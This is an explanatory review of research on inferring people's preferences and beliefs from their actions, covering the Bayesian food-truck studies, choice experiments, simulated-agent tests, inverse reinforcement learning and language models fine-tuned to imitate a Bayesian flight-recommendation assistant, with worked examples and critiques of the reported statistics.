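Participants in the food truck studies did give graded judgments. In 2011 Baker and colleagues showed people animations like the one described earlier, in which a student looks for a food truck and a building hides the far parking spot. Grey shading covered whatever the student couldn't see and changed as he walked, so participants always knew what was in his view. Across 78 trials, the animations varied his starting point, his route, the shape of the buildings and whether the far spot held a truck.

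After each trial, participants used a seven-point scale to rate how much the student liked each of the three trucks. They also rated what he had thought, before setting off, about whether the hidden spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Seventeen people from a subject pool at MIT took part. The analysis excluded one participant who had misunderstood the instructions, and the 24 trials that stopped partway through the walk, because many participants said these had confused them.

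On the remaining 54 trials, the full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings of desire and 0.76 with their ratings of belief. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a simplified model in which the student always knows where the trucks are, and 0.61 and 0.39 for another in which he starts with a belief but never revises it. The second simplified model does poorly whenever the student turns round, because it cannot represent him changing his mind on seeing the far spot and has to assign him a strange initial belief.

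The 2017 paper by Baker and colleagues seems to reanalyse the same ratings. It describes the same number of men and women from the same pool, the same exclusion and the same 78 scenarios, so its first experiment is probably not an independent confirmation. However, the later analysis includes the unfinished walks and omits five scenarios in which no rational student would have taken the route shown. Those five had produced most of the model's largest errors in 2011.

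The second experiment in the 2017 paper, with the hidden food carts, was new. The researchers recruited 176 participants online and told them which food the walker liked best, so the experiment tests how people infer the state of the world from the walker's actions when they already know the walker's preferences. The table shows each model's correlation with people's average judgments in both experiments.

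| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | – | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | False or incomplete beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | The effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| MotionHeuristic | Mental states altogether | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

NoCost does badly because the student's long walk round the building is only weak evidence of what he hoped to find there unless he minds walking.

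MotionHeuristic is the strongest alternative to the full model. It predicts ratings from the direction in which the agent moves, using weights fitted to people's answers, and it matched the full model on beliefs. People might therefore judge belief by a simple cue, such as assuming that someone who walks towards a hidden spot expects to find something there. Baker and colleagues point out that the heuristic's predictions fell into two clumps and varied little within each. It also did worse than every other model on desires, and needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 different ones in the second. The case for inverse planning is that one model accounts for all three columns, since the belief ratings alone don't favour either model.

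The correlation of 0.91 for desires also needs careful interpretation, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck, or looking round the corner and coming back. Desire ratings differed between types but hardly at all within them. Once the analysis controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable correlation with the ratings (0.07, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.20). The high overall correlation therefore reflects how well the model predicts differences between the seven types, not differences between scenarios of the same type.

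### Why beliefs are harder to judge than desires

The 2011 paper suggests that people's actions usually indicate what they want but seldom what they believe. If a woman reaches for a glass, an observer can tell from her movements that she wants the drink, but can't tell what she thinks is in it.

In the later analysis, small changes in the layout of the campus changed belief ratings considerably but barely affected desire ratings. The full model's predictions showed the same pattern, varying about three times as much for beliefs as for desires within a scenario type. A model therefore has to get more detail right when it predicts beliefs.

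A calculation with invented numbers shows why layout should matter in this way. Suppose the student gets 10 more units of utility from Mexican food than from Korean, and going to look behind the building lowers his utility by 2. The trip is worthwhile if he thinks there is at least a 0.2 chance that the Mexican truck is there. If a longer building raises the loss to 6, he needs a chance of at least 0.6. An observer who sees him go should therefore infer a much stronger belief when the building is longer, but would rank the trucks in the same order either way.

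Some walks reveal very little about what the student believes. A student who goes straight to the Korean truck may like Korean food best, or may doubt that anything better has come to campus. As in the noodle shop example, a belief affects behaviour only if the agent cares about what the belief concerns.

### Learning a taste from choices

Other experiments use no map and show people choices between options. In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum asked 480 people to predict a choice from one earlier choice. In one scenario, John chooses a holiday with 3 days on the beach and 4 on a cruise over one with 4 days on the beach and 2 on a cruise. Participants then predict whether, the next year, he will choose a holiday with 5 days of each or one with 8 days on the beach and 2 on a cruise.

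One of the paper's utility functions is a weighted sum of days, with weight w on each beach day and 1 − w on each cruise day. John's first choice was worth 4 − w to him and the package he turned down was worth 2 + 2w, so ignoring noise, w must be below 2/3. Next year's even package is worth 5 and the beach-heavy one 2 + 6w, so he should take the even package if w is below 1/2. Given his first choice and the paper's prior, which favours middling weights, the probability that w is below 1/2 is 0.68.

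A cruder rule gives the same answer without calculating utilities. John chose the package with more cruise days, so he likes cruises and will choose whichever package has more cruise days. This rule predicts with certainty that he will choose the even package.

Other scenarios used goods that can replace each other, such as two brands of cherry soda, or goods that must go together, such as bicycle wheels and frames. In the four scenarios with interchangeable goods, people's judgments correlated at 0.83 to 0.95 with the matching utility function and at 0.76 to 0.96 with the "more of the favourite" rule. For goods that must go together, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.87 with the matching utility function and 0.70 to 0.94 with a rule that copied the ratio in the earlier choice.

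The simple rules do as well as inverse planning on these figures. Bergen and colleagues found one advantage for the utility models, which better reproduced how people's confidence varied from choice to choice. Because the question was about what John *should* take, participants may have mixed their own idea of a good holiday with their inference about his.

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied a wider range of choices. Participants ranked 47 choices between bundles of items by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked an item, X. Picking X over four other sweets, each offered on its own, is strong evidence. Picking a bag of X and three other sweets over a bag with one sweet is weak evidence, because almost anyone would take four sweets over one.

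Softmax choice gives this result. Suppose every ordinary sweet is worth 1, X is worth 3 to someone who loves it and 1 to everyone else, and alpha = 1. An X-lover picks X from five single sweets with probability 0.65 and anyone else does so with probability 0.20, so an observer who starts at even odds raises the probability that the chooser loves X to 0.76. An X-lover picks the bag of four over the bag of one with probability 0.99 and anyone else does so with probability 0.95, so the same observer moves only to 0.51.

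The model's rankings agreed with people's. In a further experiment, which repeated and extended a 1974 study, participants compared pairs of choices. The model predicted a result that earlier theories could not explain. Those theories infer preferences from features of a choice, such as how many options the person turned down, and give no clear rule for cases where the features conflict. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Evaluating computational models of preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011), also found that the inverse model did better than a feature-based one.

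In their third experiment, participants did not expect choosers to maximise utility perfectly. This supports softmax as a description of what observers assume, whether or not it accurately describes how people choose.

### Following one agent through twenty episodes

The choice experiments above follow each person only briefly. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) had 198 people watch a computer-controlled agent for 20 episodes as it moved round a grid containing four coloured objects. Halfway through each episode, participants guessed the agent's next step and which object it was trying to reach, then saw the rest of its path. Afterwards they made the same two kinds of prediction in six new grids.

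The researchers compared these predictions with those of a memory model, which stores what it has seen and gives more weight to frequent and recent experiences. The two did not differ significantly on either kind of prediction at any of three levels of difficulty. This does not establish that the two are equal, and the memory model had 500 training episodes while people had 20. The experiment also did not compare people with any other model. Still, the result suggests that an observer might predict familiar agents fairly well by remembering what they did, without working out why.

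Unlike in the food truck studies, participants' answers in this study could be scored as right or wrong. The right answer was the object the agent actually reached, which was sometimes a less valuable one nearby. This happened more often in the difficult grids, where the most valuable object was at least four steps further away than a distractor. A participant who had correctly inferred the agent's favourite could be marked wrong, so the scores measure how well people predicted the agent's behaviour and only indirectly how well they knew its preferences.

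### Children

Bergen and colleagues cite Repacholi and Gopnik's finding that by 18 months children know that other people's preferences can differ from their own, and can infer those preferences after watching several choices. They also cite a study by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman in which preschoolers took a choice as stronger evidence of a preference when it was less likely to happen by chance. For example, someone who takes five red sweets in a row from a large jar probably likes red ones if only a fifth of the sweets are red, because five random picks would all be red only about 3 times in 10,000. If four fifths are red, five random picks would all be red about a third of the time. According to Jern and colleagues, a 2014 study by Lucas and others tested a model almost identical to theirs against children's inferences from 11 choices.

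Children seem to understand beliefs later than goals. According to earlier research summarised in the 2011 food truck paper, infants can infer goals from actions at five months, but children infer beliefs only in a rudimentary way at about a year and a half and robustly by age four.

If so, younger children should have particular trouble with ignorant choosers. Suppose two puppets each take a biscuit from a red box. One has also looked inside a blue box and seen cake there, while the other doesn't know about the cake. An observer who keeps track of what each puppet knows learns that the first prefers biscuits to cake, but learns very little about the second's preference. A child who can infer what someone wants but not what they don't know would say that both prefer biscuits. This prediction combines separate findings about desires and beliefs, none of which tests it directly. Baker and colleagues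 tested only adults, so their experiments don't show at what age children can make the same inferences.

### New work on inverse planning and a rival theory

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extended the approach to people who act together. They ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants. In a typical story, two people at a food truck take turns biting a burrito, fetch a knife to divide it, or leave without sharing. Participants rated how much the pair wanted the food, or how close their relationship was, before and after reading what the pair did.

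In the model, an action has a cost in effort and a cost in discomfort, where

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, and γ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. If biting from the same burrito has a risk of 2 and γ is 1, the discomfort is 1.8 for a pair with intimacy 0.1 and 0.2 for a pair with intimacy 0.9. Near-strangers who share a burrito must therefore want it more than close friends who do, and participants inferred this.

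They also made the inference in the other direction. They took biting from the same burrito as a sign of a close relationship, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. These explanations competed in the same way as those at the noodle shop.

The full model's correlations with people's average changes of opinion were about 0.99 in all three pairs of experiments. A version without discomfort could not explain why the relationship mattered, and a version with only discomfort did not capture the effects of hunger and effort. The fit is less striking because a language model listed the alternative actions and scored their effort and risk, so the inputs included some human knowledge of social life, although the simplified versions used language-model inputs too. It is also less striking because the reported results include an extension that Chen and colleagues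 added after registering their plan. Each judgment concerned a single action, so the experiments don't show how people revise an opinion over several meetings.

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes a rival account. It criticises Bayesian models for generally taking beliefs as given, when the difficult part is reconstructing them from what a person has seen and heard. This criticism is only partly fair to the food truck model, which needs a prior over the student's initial belief but derives each later belief from what he sees.

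In the rival theory, an observer tries out one explanation at a time and stops when the behaviour makes enough sense. One version of its rule for confidence is

confidence = 1 − (1 − fit of explanation 1) × (1 − fit of explanation 2) × …

Three explanations that each fit the behaviour at 0.5 give a confidence of 0.875. This is confidence that the behaviour can be explained, not that any of the explanations is right. A Bayesian observer with equal priors would give each of the three a probability of one third.

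The theory also holds that a failed attempt to explain someone leaves a trace that affects later attempts. Experimenters could test this by showing two groups the same episodes in different orders. Order makes no difference to a Bayesian observer if the episodes are independent, so a difference between the groups would count against the Bayesian account, although ordinary forgetting could also produce one. The paper reports no new data from human judges.

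### Human judgment as a standard

High agreement between a model and people is good evidence about how people reason. The food truck and burrito experiments give us good reason to think that observers consider both effort and competing explanations. Agreement is also useful in practice, because a machine whose inferences resemble ours will be easier for us to understand.

These experiments don't test whether the inferences are true, because the student, Alice and Beth were invented and had no real preferences to check against. A model and human judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. If the judges assumed, like the observer in the earlier example, that a noodle-lover knew the shop was open, they would make the same wrong inference as that observer and agree with it almost perfectly.

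Baker and colleagues think that inferences about people walking to food may well be correct, because people probably plan such walks efficiently and expect others to do the same. In other settings people plan badly, and observers may still treat them as rational. Participants in the study by Evans and colleagues did allow for temptation. However, it is easier to know that people give in to temptation than to know how often they do, and the inferred preference can depend on that frequency.

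Fitting a model to people's judgments can make it less accurate at inferring preferences. Baker and colleagues chose the value of their noise parameter that best matched people's ratings, which is sensible if the aim is to describe the observers. But if real walkers are noisier than observers imagine, a model with the correct amount of noise would infer preferences better, even though it would match the ratings less well.

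Human judgments still have some value as evidence. People infer one another's preferences every day and sometimes find out that they were wrong, for example when a present goes unused. They also decide what the word "prefers" means, which, as with Beth's donuts, no observation of the agent can settle. On that question, people's answers are relevant evidence, but of a shared convention rather than a hidden fact about the agent. Some of the 23 people who chose donuts in Experiment 3 may have understood the detour but meant something else by "prefers".

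Evans and colleagues list alternatives to human judgment as a priority for further work. One option is to have people record their preferences privately, then let observers infer them from choices alone. These records could be wrong too, since people misreport what they like, but they would be independent of the observers' assumptions. The other option is to build the agent, so that its utilities are known before anyone tries to infer them.

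## Tests on simulated agents

Researchers who build an agent can record its behaviour, give an algorithm only the recording, and compare what the algorithm infers with the settings that produced the behaviour.

Researchers can score an algorithm by comparing the preferences or beliefs it infers with the agent's true ones, or by testing how well it predicts where the agent will go next. They can also have a second agent act on the inferred preferences and measure how well its actions satisfy the true ones. An algorithm can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

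If researchers assume softmax choice both when they build a simulated agent and when they infer its preferences, a good score shows that the inference works when that assumption is true, but not that the assumption is true of people.

### Pedestrians who think open places are closed

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians on a network of paths with 24 destinations, four for each of six activities, such as studying, exercising and getting food. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences. For every trip, the simulator picks an activity according to those preferences, then a destination for that activity, then a route close to the shortest.

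All 24 destinations are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed, and it never goes to those. The agent at the noodle shop made the opposite mistake, thinking a closed place was open. The pedestrians also never discover their mistakes.

The algorithm is a neural network that receives ten older trips, five recent trips and the first part of the current trip, all by the same pedestrian. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences from the older trips, and the pedestrian's beliefs by comparing the older trips with the recent ones. If the pedestrian used to eat at one cafe regularly but has not been there lately, the pedestrian may think the cafe has closed. The network then predicts the current destination from these estimates and the walk so far.

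When a pedestrian stops visiting a place, this is useful evidence of a false belief only if the pedestrian used to go there often. If a pedestrian would choose the cafe on 40 per cent of trips when it thought the cafe was open, the probability that it would miss the cafe on five trips in a row by chance is 0.6⁵, or 0.08. About 13.5 per cent of the pedestrians' beliefs are false, so an observer who starts from that figure should raise the probability of a false belief about the cafe to 0.67 after five trips without a visit. If the pedestrian would choose the cafe on only 10 per cent of trips, it would miss the cafe on all five by chance with probability 0.59, and the probability of a false belief rises only to 0.21. With 24 destinations, the average share is about 4 per cent of trips, so an observer can learn little about most of them from five trips.

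The clue also depends on preferences staying fixed. In the simulation, a pedestrian can stop visiting a favourite cafe only by chance or because it thinks the cafe is closed. A real person might be tired of the food, and the network could not represent that.

The network learned from 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians. The simulator labelled every training trip with the true preferences, beliefs and destination, but the network received no labels during testing. The study therefore tests whether a network can learn to recognise false beliefs from labelled examples, not whether it could discover them from behaviour alone. Doering and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that real records of people's movements contain no such labels.

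### How many false beliefs the network found

The network correctly inferred 76.1 per cent of the pedestrians' beliefs in the validation data, which the researchers used to choose among versions of the network. A program that always answered "open" would have been right more often, because about 86.5 per cent of the beliefs were that a place was open.

The F1 score is more informative because it measures how well the network found the false beliefs. It combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the network's "closed" answers for which the pedestrian did think the place was closed. Recall is the share of the places pedestrians thought were closed for which the network answered "closed".

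F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if both are high. A program that always answers "open" finds no false beliefs and scores 0, while the network scored 33.3 per cent. If both reported figures were calculated from all the beliefs pooled together, the results for an average pedestrian's 24 beliefs would be roughly as follows.

| What the pedestrian believed | Network answered "closed" | Network answered "open" |
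|---|---|---|
| Closed (false) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Open (true) | 3.9 | 16.8 |

The network missed more than half of the false beliefs, and nearly three-quarters of its "closed" answers were wrong. Many of these false alarms probably occurred because training penalised a missed false belief five times as heavily as a false alarm. With that penalty, the best policy is to answer "closed" whenever the probability of a false belief is above one in six, so an accuracy below 86.5 per cent does not by itself show that the network failed.

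Doering and colleagues take the network's F1 score as evidence that it can detect false beliefs, because always answering "open" would score 0. Always answering "closed" is a harder comparison, with a precision of 13.5 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 score of 24 per cent. The network's score was only a little higher than that.

On separate test data the network scored 39 per cent. The researchers then trained and tested it on pedestrians with more false beliefs, about 30 per cent of the total, and the score rose to 52 per cent. They conclude that the original score was low largely because false beliefs were rare in the data. But always answering "closed" would also score higher on the new data, 46 per cent instead of 24. The network's lead over that rule fell from 15 points to 6, so the higher score is weak evidence that it became better at finding false beliefs.

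### Predicting destinations without beliefs

Halfway through a walk, the network's first guess at the destination was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for always guessing the pedestrian's most visited destination.

Doering and colleagues then removed the part of the network that estimates beliefs and retrained the rest. The reduced network's predictions stayed within one percentage point of the full network's and were slightly better at some stages of the walk. Without the part that estimates preferences, the network's predictions were much worse.

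A network that doesn't estimate beliefs predicts where pedestrians go as well as one that does, because a pedestrian wrongly rules out at most five of the 24 places and might not have gone to those anyway. Good predictions are therefore not evidence that the network recovered the pedestrians' beliefs.

Results from a Bayesian inverse planner in the same study support this point. The planner combined the pedestrian's past visits with a softmax model of each step, and did not represent beliefs about closures. With half of the walk visible, it was right 35 per cent of the time. With nine-tenths visible, it was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the full network. The planner had an advantage, however, because its model of the steps closely matched how the simulator produced routes.

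Doering and colleagues defend the belief component on other grounds, arguing that it lets a user ask what a pedestrian would do if it thought some place was closed. To test this, they edited the network's estimate of the pedestrian's beliefs, marking its actual destination as closed, and left the estimated preferences and the walk unchanged. A simulated pedestrian never goes to a place it thinks is closed, so the predicted probability of that destination should have fallen to zero.

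Halfway through the walk, the probability the network gave the destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for pedestrians from the training data and 2.4 points for new ones. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian, the fall remained clear only for the new ones. In the version with more false beliefs, the reported figures imply that the probability was at least 8.7 per cent on average before the change, which lowered it by only 1.1 points.

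Changing the estimated preferences had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced them with a strong preference for another activity, the predicted probability of that activity's destinations rose by 13 to 34 points, depending on the pedestrians and how the researchers constructed the new preferences. The network's destination predictions therefore depend heavily on its preference estimates but very little on its belief estimates.

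### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

An algorithm can also predict actions well after inferring the wrong preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They studied whether an algorithm could learn from data how someone plans, so that researchers would not have to guess the person's biases in advance.

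The simulated agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. One agent planned optimally. The others included Naive and Sophisticated planners like Alice and Beth, an agent that looked only a short way ahead, and agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would work. Every agent also had a noisy version that followed the softmax rule.

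The researchers used a neural network to learn a way of planning. The network takes a map and a set of rewards and produces actions. In one method, it learns to imitate an agent in 7,000 grids where the rewards are known. In a new grid, the algorithm keeps the network fixed and adjusts the rewards until the network's actions match the agent's. Another method, which works without known rewards, trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

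The researchers scored the inferred rewards by planning with them and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also measured how well each method predicted the agent's actions after the walls moved. The table gives the results for the agent that planned optimally.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Learn planning and rewards together, from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
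| Learn them together, starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn planning first, from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Use an exact planner, with no learning | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted actions best recovered almost nothing useful about what the agent wanted. Because it learned both the planner and the rewards from scratch, an error in the planner could make up for an error in the rewards, which is the ambiguity behind Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. The exact planner inferred the best rewards but made the worst predictions. Shah and colleagues note that several actions are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict which one the agent will take.

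They conclude that learning someone's biases helps, but less than replacing an exact planner with an approximate neural network hurts. Their full results support this only for agents without noise. For those six agents, rewards inferred with the exact planner earned 96 per cent of the maximum on average, and rewards inferred with the planner learned from known rewards earned 87 per cent. For the six noisy agents, the figures were 48 and 92 per cent. The exact planner assumed an optimal agent. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a better comparison, but the paper does not report one.

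A wrong assumption about how the agent plans can also greatly reduce the reward earned. For the noisy version of the Naive planner, rewards inferred with the learned planner led to 98.5 per cent of the maximum reward. A neural network trained to imitate a softmax agent without the Naive planner's bias led to 77.3 per cent, and one trained to imitate an optimal agent led to 52.8 per cent. For an agent whose only flaw was softmax noise, assuming optimal choice led to 8.5 per cent.

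Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated different kinds of irrationality by changing the equation that defines optimal planning. They showed that an irrational agent can reveal more about its rewards than a perfectly rational one, as long as the observer models the irrationality correctly. This is because irrationality can increase the mutual information between behaviour and rewards, which is the average amount by which seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the rewards.

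When Alice gave in to temptation on her walk, an observer could put both a lower and an upper limit on how much she valued the cafe. If a perfectly consistent walker had gone past the donuts to the cafe, the observer would have learned only that the walker valued the cafe more than the donuts.

### Learning about an agent from its past episodes

The idea of using a network to learn about an agent from its past episodes goes back to *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018). Inverse planning usually requires researchers to specify by hand how agents plan. To avoid this, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on many simulated agents to predict each agent's behaviour in a new episode from some of its past ones.

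One part of the network converts each past episode into a list of numbers and adds the lists to form a summary of the agent. A second part summarises the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare what the network has learned about agents in general to a prior, and its summary of one agent to a posterior.

Adding the lists resembles Bayesian updating over independent episodes, because the order of the episodes makes no difference. The summary therefore cannot show whether an agent has stopped going to a shop or only just started. Doering and colleagues' network keeps some of that information by processing the five recent trips separately from the ten earlier ones.

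The first experiment tested whether the network had learned to update its predictions as a Bayesian observer would. The agents could move in four directions or stay still, and each chose at random with its own fixed probabilities. Most agents in one population almost always repeated the same action, while those in another mixed their actions much more. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent will repeat a single observed action is 0.96 in the first population and 0.25 in the second. The network's predictions came close to those of an exact Bayesian observer. Like a Bayesian observer with the wrong prior, it did worse when the researchers trained it on one population and tested it on another.

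In later experiments, the agents could see only part of their surroundings. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that the network learned to allow for the agents' false beliefs when predicting their behaviour, although nobody had programmed it to. It also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, a standard test for children in which Sally leaves an object in one place and Anne moves it while Sally is away. To pass, an observer must expect Sally to look where she left it.

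In another experiment, the researchers trained the network to predict the agents' beliefs, and its predictions included the agents' false beliefs. The researchers had built the agents to estimate where objects were, so the training data could include a record of each agent's beliefs. The pedestrian study depends on the same kind of record.

### False beliefs about what actions do

People can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions. A driver may brake too late on an icy road because they expect the car to stop as it would on a dry one. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assume that such a person acts almost optimally for the world as they imagine it.

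The first stage of their method uses tasks whose goals are known to find the beliefs about actions that best explain what the person does. The second stage keeps those beliefs fixed and infers what the person wants in new tasks. The first stage needs more than one task because, if the person only ever headed for one target, a belief that every action leads straight to that target would explain anything they did. Observing the person head for several targets rules out this explanation.

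In one test, a simulated user moved around a 7-by-7 grid but had mixed up the controls, so pressing "left" might move it down. A standard method that assumed the user understood the controls failed to recover the user's rewards. The two-stage method recovered them accurately. A third method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

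Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help from the algorithm and 45 without. Without help, the players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The algorithm used this to estimate where a player expected each action to take the spacecraft, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

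With this help, players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

Reddy and colleagues say these results give them confidence in the inferred beliefs, but the help may have worked simply by slowing the spacecraft, which it did by 30 per cent on average. A slower spacecraft might be easier to land even for someone who knew the game's true speed but could not react fast enough. Players made 84 actions a minute with help and 18 without. A third condition, which slowed the spacecraft by the same amount without using the inferred beliefs, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The study also didn't test whether the method could infer people's preferences, because the aim of the game was known from the start.

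### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

In many situations, an observer has no tasks with known goals from which to learn a person's beliefs first. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate both at once. As at the noodle shop, the difficulty is that a strong preference and a falsely optimistic belief can explain the same action. Their solution is a prior that favours agents with accurate beliefs:

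log prior = λ × sum of log P(what happened | the agent's beliefs) + a constant

The sum covers every observed step, and λ controls how strongly the prior favours accuracy.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 100 walks of 50 steps each, in which a simulated expert went from one corner of a 5 by 5 grid to the opposite corner. Suppose one agent type assigns a probability of 1 to the actual result of every step, and another assigns 0.9. Over the 5,000 steps, the prior favours the first type by a factor of only 1.7 if λ is 0.001, but by more than 10¹⁰⁰ if λ is 0.5, which practically rules out the second type.

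The results changed in the same way. The researchers expressed the inferred rewards as probabilities across the squares, so a correct inference would give the goal a probability of 1. The inferred probability was 0.21 with λ at 0.001, 0.43 at 0.5 and 0.41 at 10. With the weakest prior, the inferred beliefs also included diagonal moves towards the goal, which the grid did not allow. The algorithm had attributed part of the expert's behaviour to false optimism, when the expert just wanted to reach the corner.

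Since this expert knew how the grid worked, a prior that favoured accurate beliefs was likely to help. For an agent with false beliefs, the same prior could cause the opposite error, leading the observer to mistake the agent's optimism for a strong preference. Wei and colleagues did not test such an agent. In their other experiments, with simulated walking and hopping robots, they measured how well the robots performed after learning from an expert, not whether the algorithm had recovered the expert's beliefs. Their methods had the best results in six of nine settings. They leave the choice of a suitable prior for people with biases to future work.

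## Language models that learn a user's preferences over repeated choices

The algorithms in those simulations each had a built-in method for inferring preferences, but large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, do not. People still use these models for tasks such as booking travel, where good advice depends on learning what the user likes.

### The flight test

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn from a user's choices. In each of five rounds, the model receives three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight they prefer.

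The user's tastes are four fixed weights, one per feature, each equal to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means the user wants less of the feature, such as a lower price. Excluding the user with no preferences, whose weights are all 0, leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. Every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the user always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum of features.

The ideal observer for this task, the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 1 and 0, dropping every user who would have chosen differently. It then recommends the best flight according to the average weights of the remaining users.

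In a smaller case, two choices can be enough to identify the user. Suppose price and duration are the only features, which leaves 24 possible users, and each round offers two flights. In the first round, the user chooses a cheap, slow flight (price 0.2, duration 0.8) over a more expensive, faster one (0.7 and 0.2), which leaves 12 possible users. In the second round, the user chooses a flight at 0.5 and 0.2 over a cheaper, slower one (0.2 and 0.9). Of the 12, only the user with weight −1 on price and −0.5 on duration would make that choice.

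However, the method cannot recover from a user's mistakes. If this user had carelessly taken the cheap flight in the second round, the observer would have permanently ruled out the true user. Of the 11 possible users that would have remained, nine like long flights and two don't care about duration.

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian Assistant predicted the user's choice 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

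Most untrained language models hardly improved between the first round and the fifth. The smallest ones stayed between 36 and 38 per cent. The best, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, rose from 45 to 58 per cent, a score the ideal observer reached after one round. People who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users improved from 39 to 47 per cent. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the test to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether newer ones trained to reason in words would benefit from the same teaching.

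### Learning from an observer's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models further. One version of each learned to reproduce the user's true choices, and the other learned to reproduce the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
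|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B | 37, then 37 | 50, then 61 | 57, then 76 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 36, then 38 | 48, then 62 | 57, then 75 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 37, then 37 | 43, then 53 | 55, then 68 |

A model learns better from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, even though some are wrong, than from the user's true choices. After one round, even the ideal observer fails to predict about 42 per cent of choices, because they depend on tastes that the user hasn't yet revealed. A model trained on true choices is therefore often corrected for making the best possible guess. The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations depend only on the conversation so far, which the model can also see.

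The improvement carried over to other tasks. On hotels, which the models had not seen in training, the versions taught by the Bayesian Assistant scored 59 to 66 per cent after the last round, compared with 36 to 41 per cent for the untrained versions. The taught versions also improved on a shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian observer is hard to build because the set of possible preferences is so large and vague.

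Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. On these choices, the untrained models did well from the start but still didn't improve over the rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a good guess about most people, so a model can score well in the first round without learning anything about the individual.

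Every assistant did worse with real people than with simulated ones, because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences. The models taught by the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself, but this is weaker evidence for language models than it seems, because the Bayesian Assistant cannot account for users' mistakes. A softmax observer, which can, would have been a fairer comparison.

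### Where the trained models are Bayesian

A model can make the same recommendations as a Bayesian observer without reasoning like one. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, therefore separately examines the flight the model recommends, the probabilities it gives to all three flights, and the beliefs about the user that researchers can decode from its internal states. The main results are for Gemma 2.

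The version taught by the Bayesian Assistant recommended the same flight as the Assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on true choices. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires when a user's tastes are fixed.

The two versions differed more in their probabilities. When the Bayesian-taught model disagreed with its teacher, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the teacher's second choice and 17 per cent to the teacher's last. The other version gave 48 and 26 per cent. The Bayesian-taught model's uncertainty also followed the teacher's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other version.

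Both versions were more decisive than the Bayesian benchmark. The Bayesian-taught model gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, while the benchmark gave its choice 0.46. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the models may be less sensitive to fine differences in uncertainty. However, the benchmark's probabilities come from a softmax rule with alpha = 1, even though these users choose without noise. Qiu and colleagues found that the Bayesian-taught model predicted 76 per cent of users' choices correctly after five rounds, so an average confidence of 0.74 may be about right.

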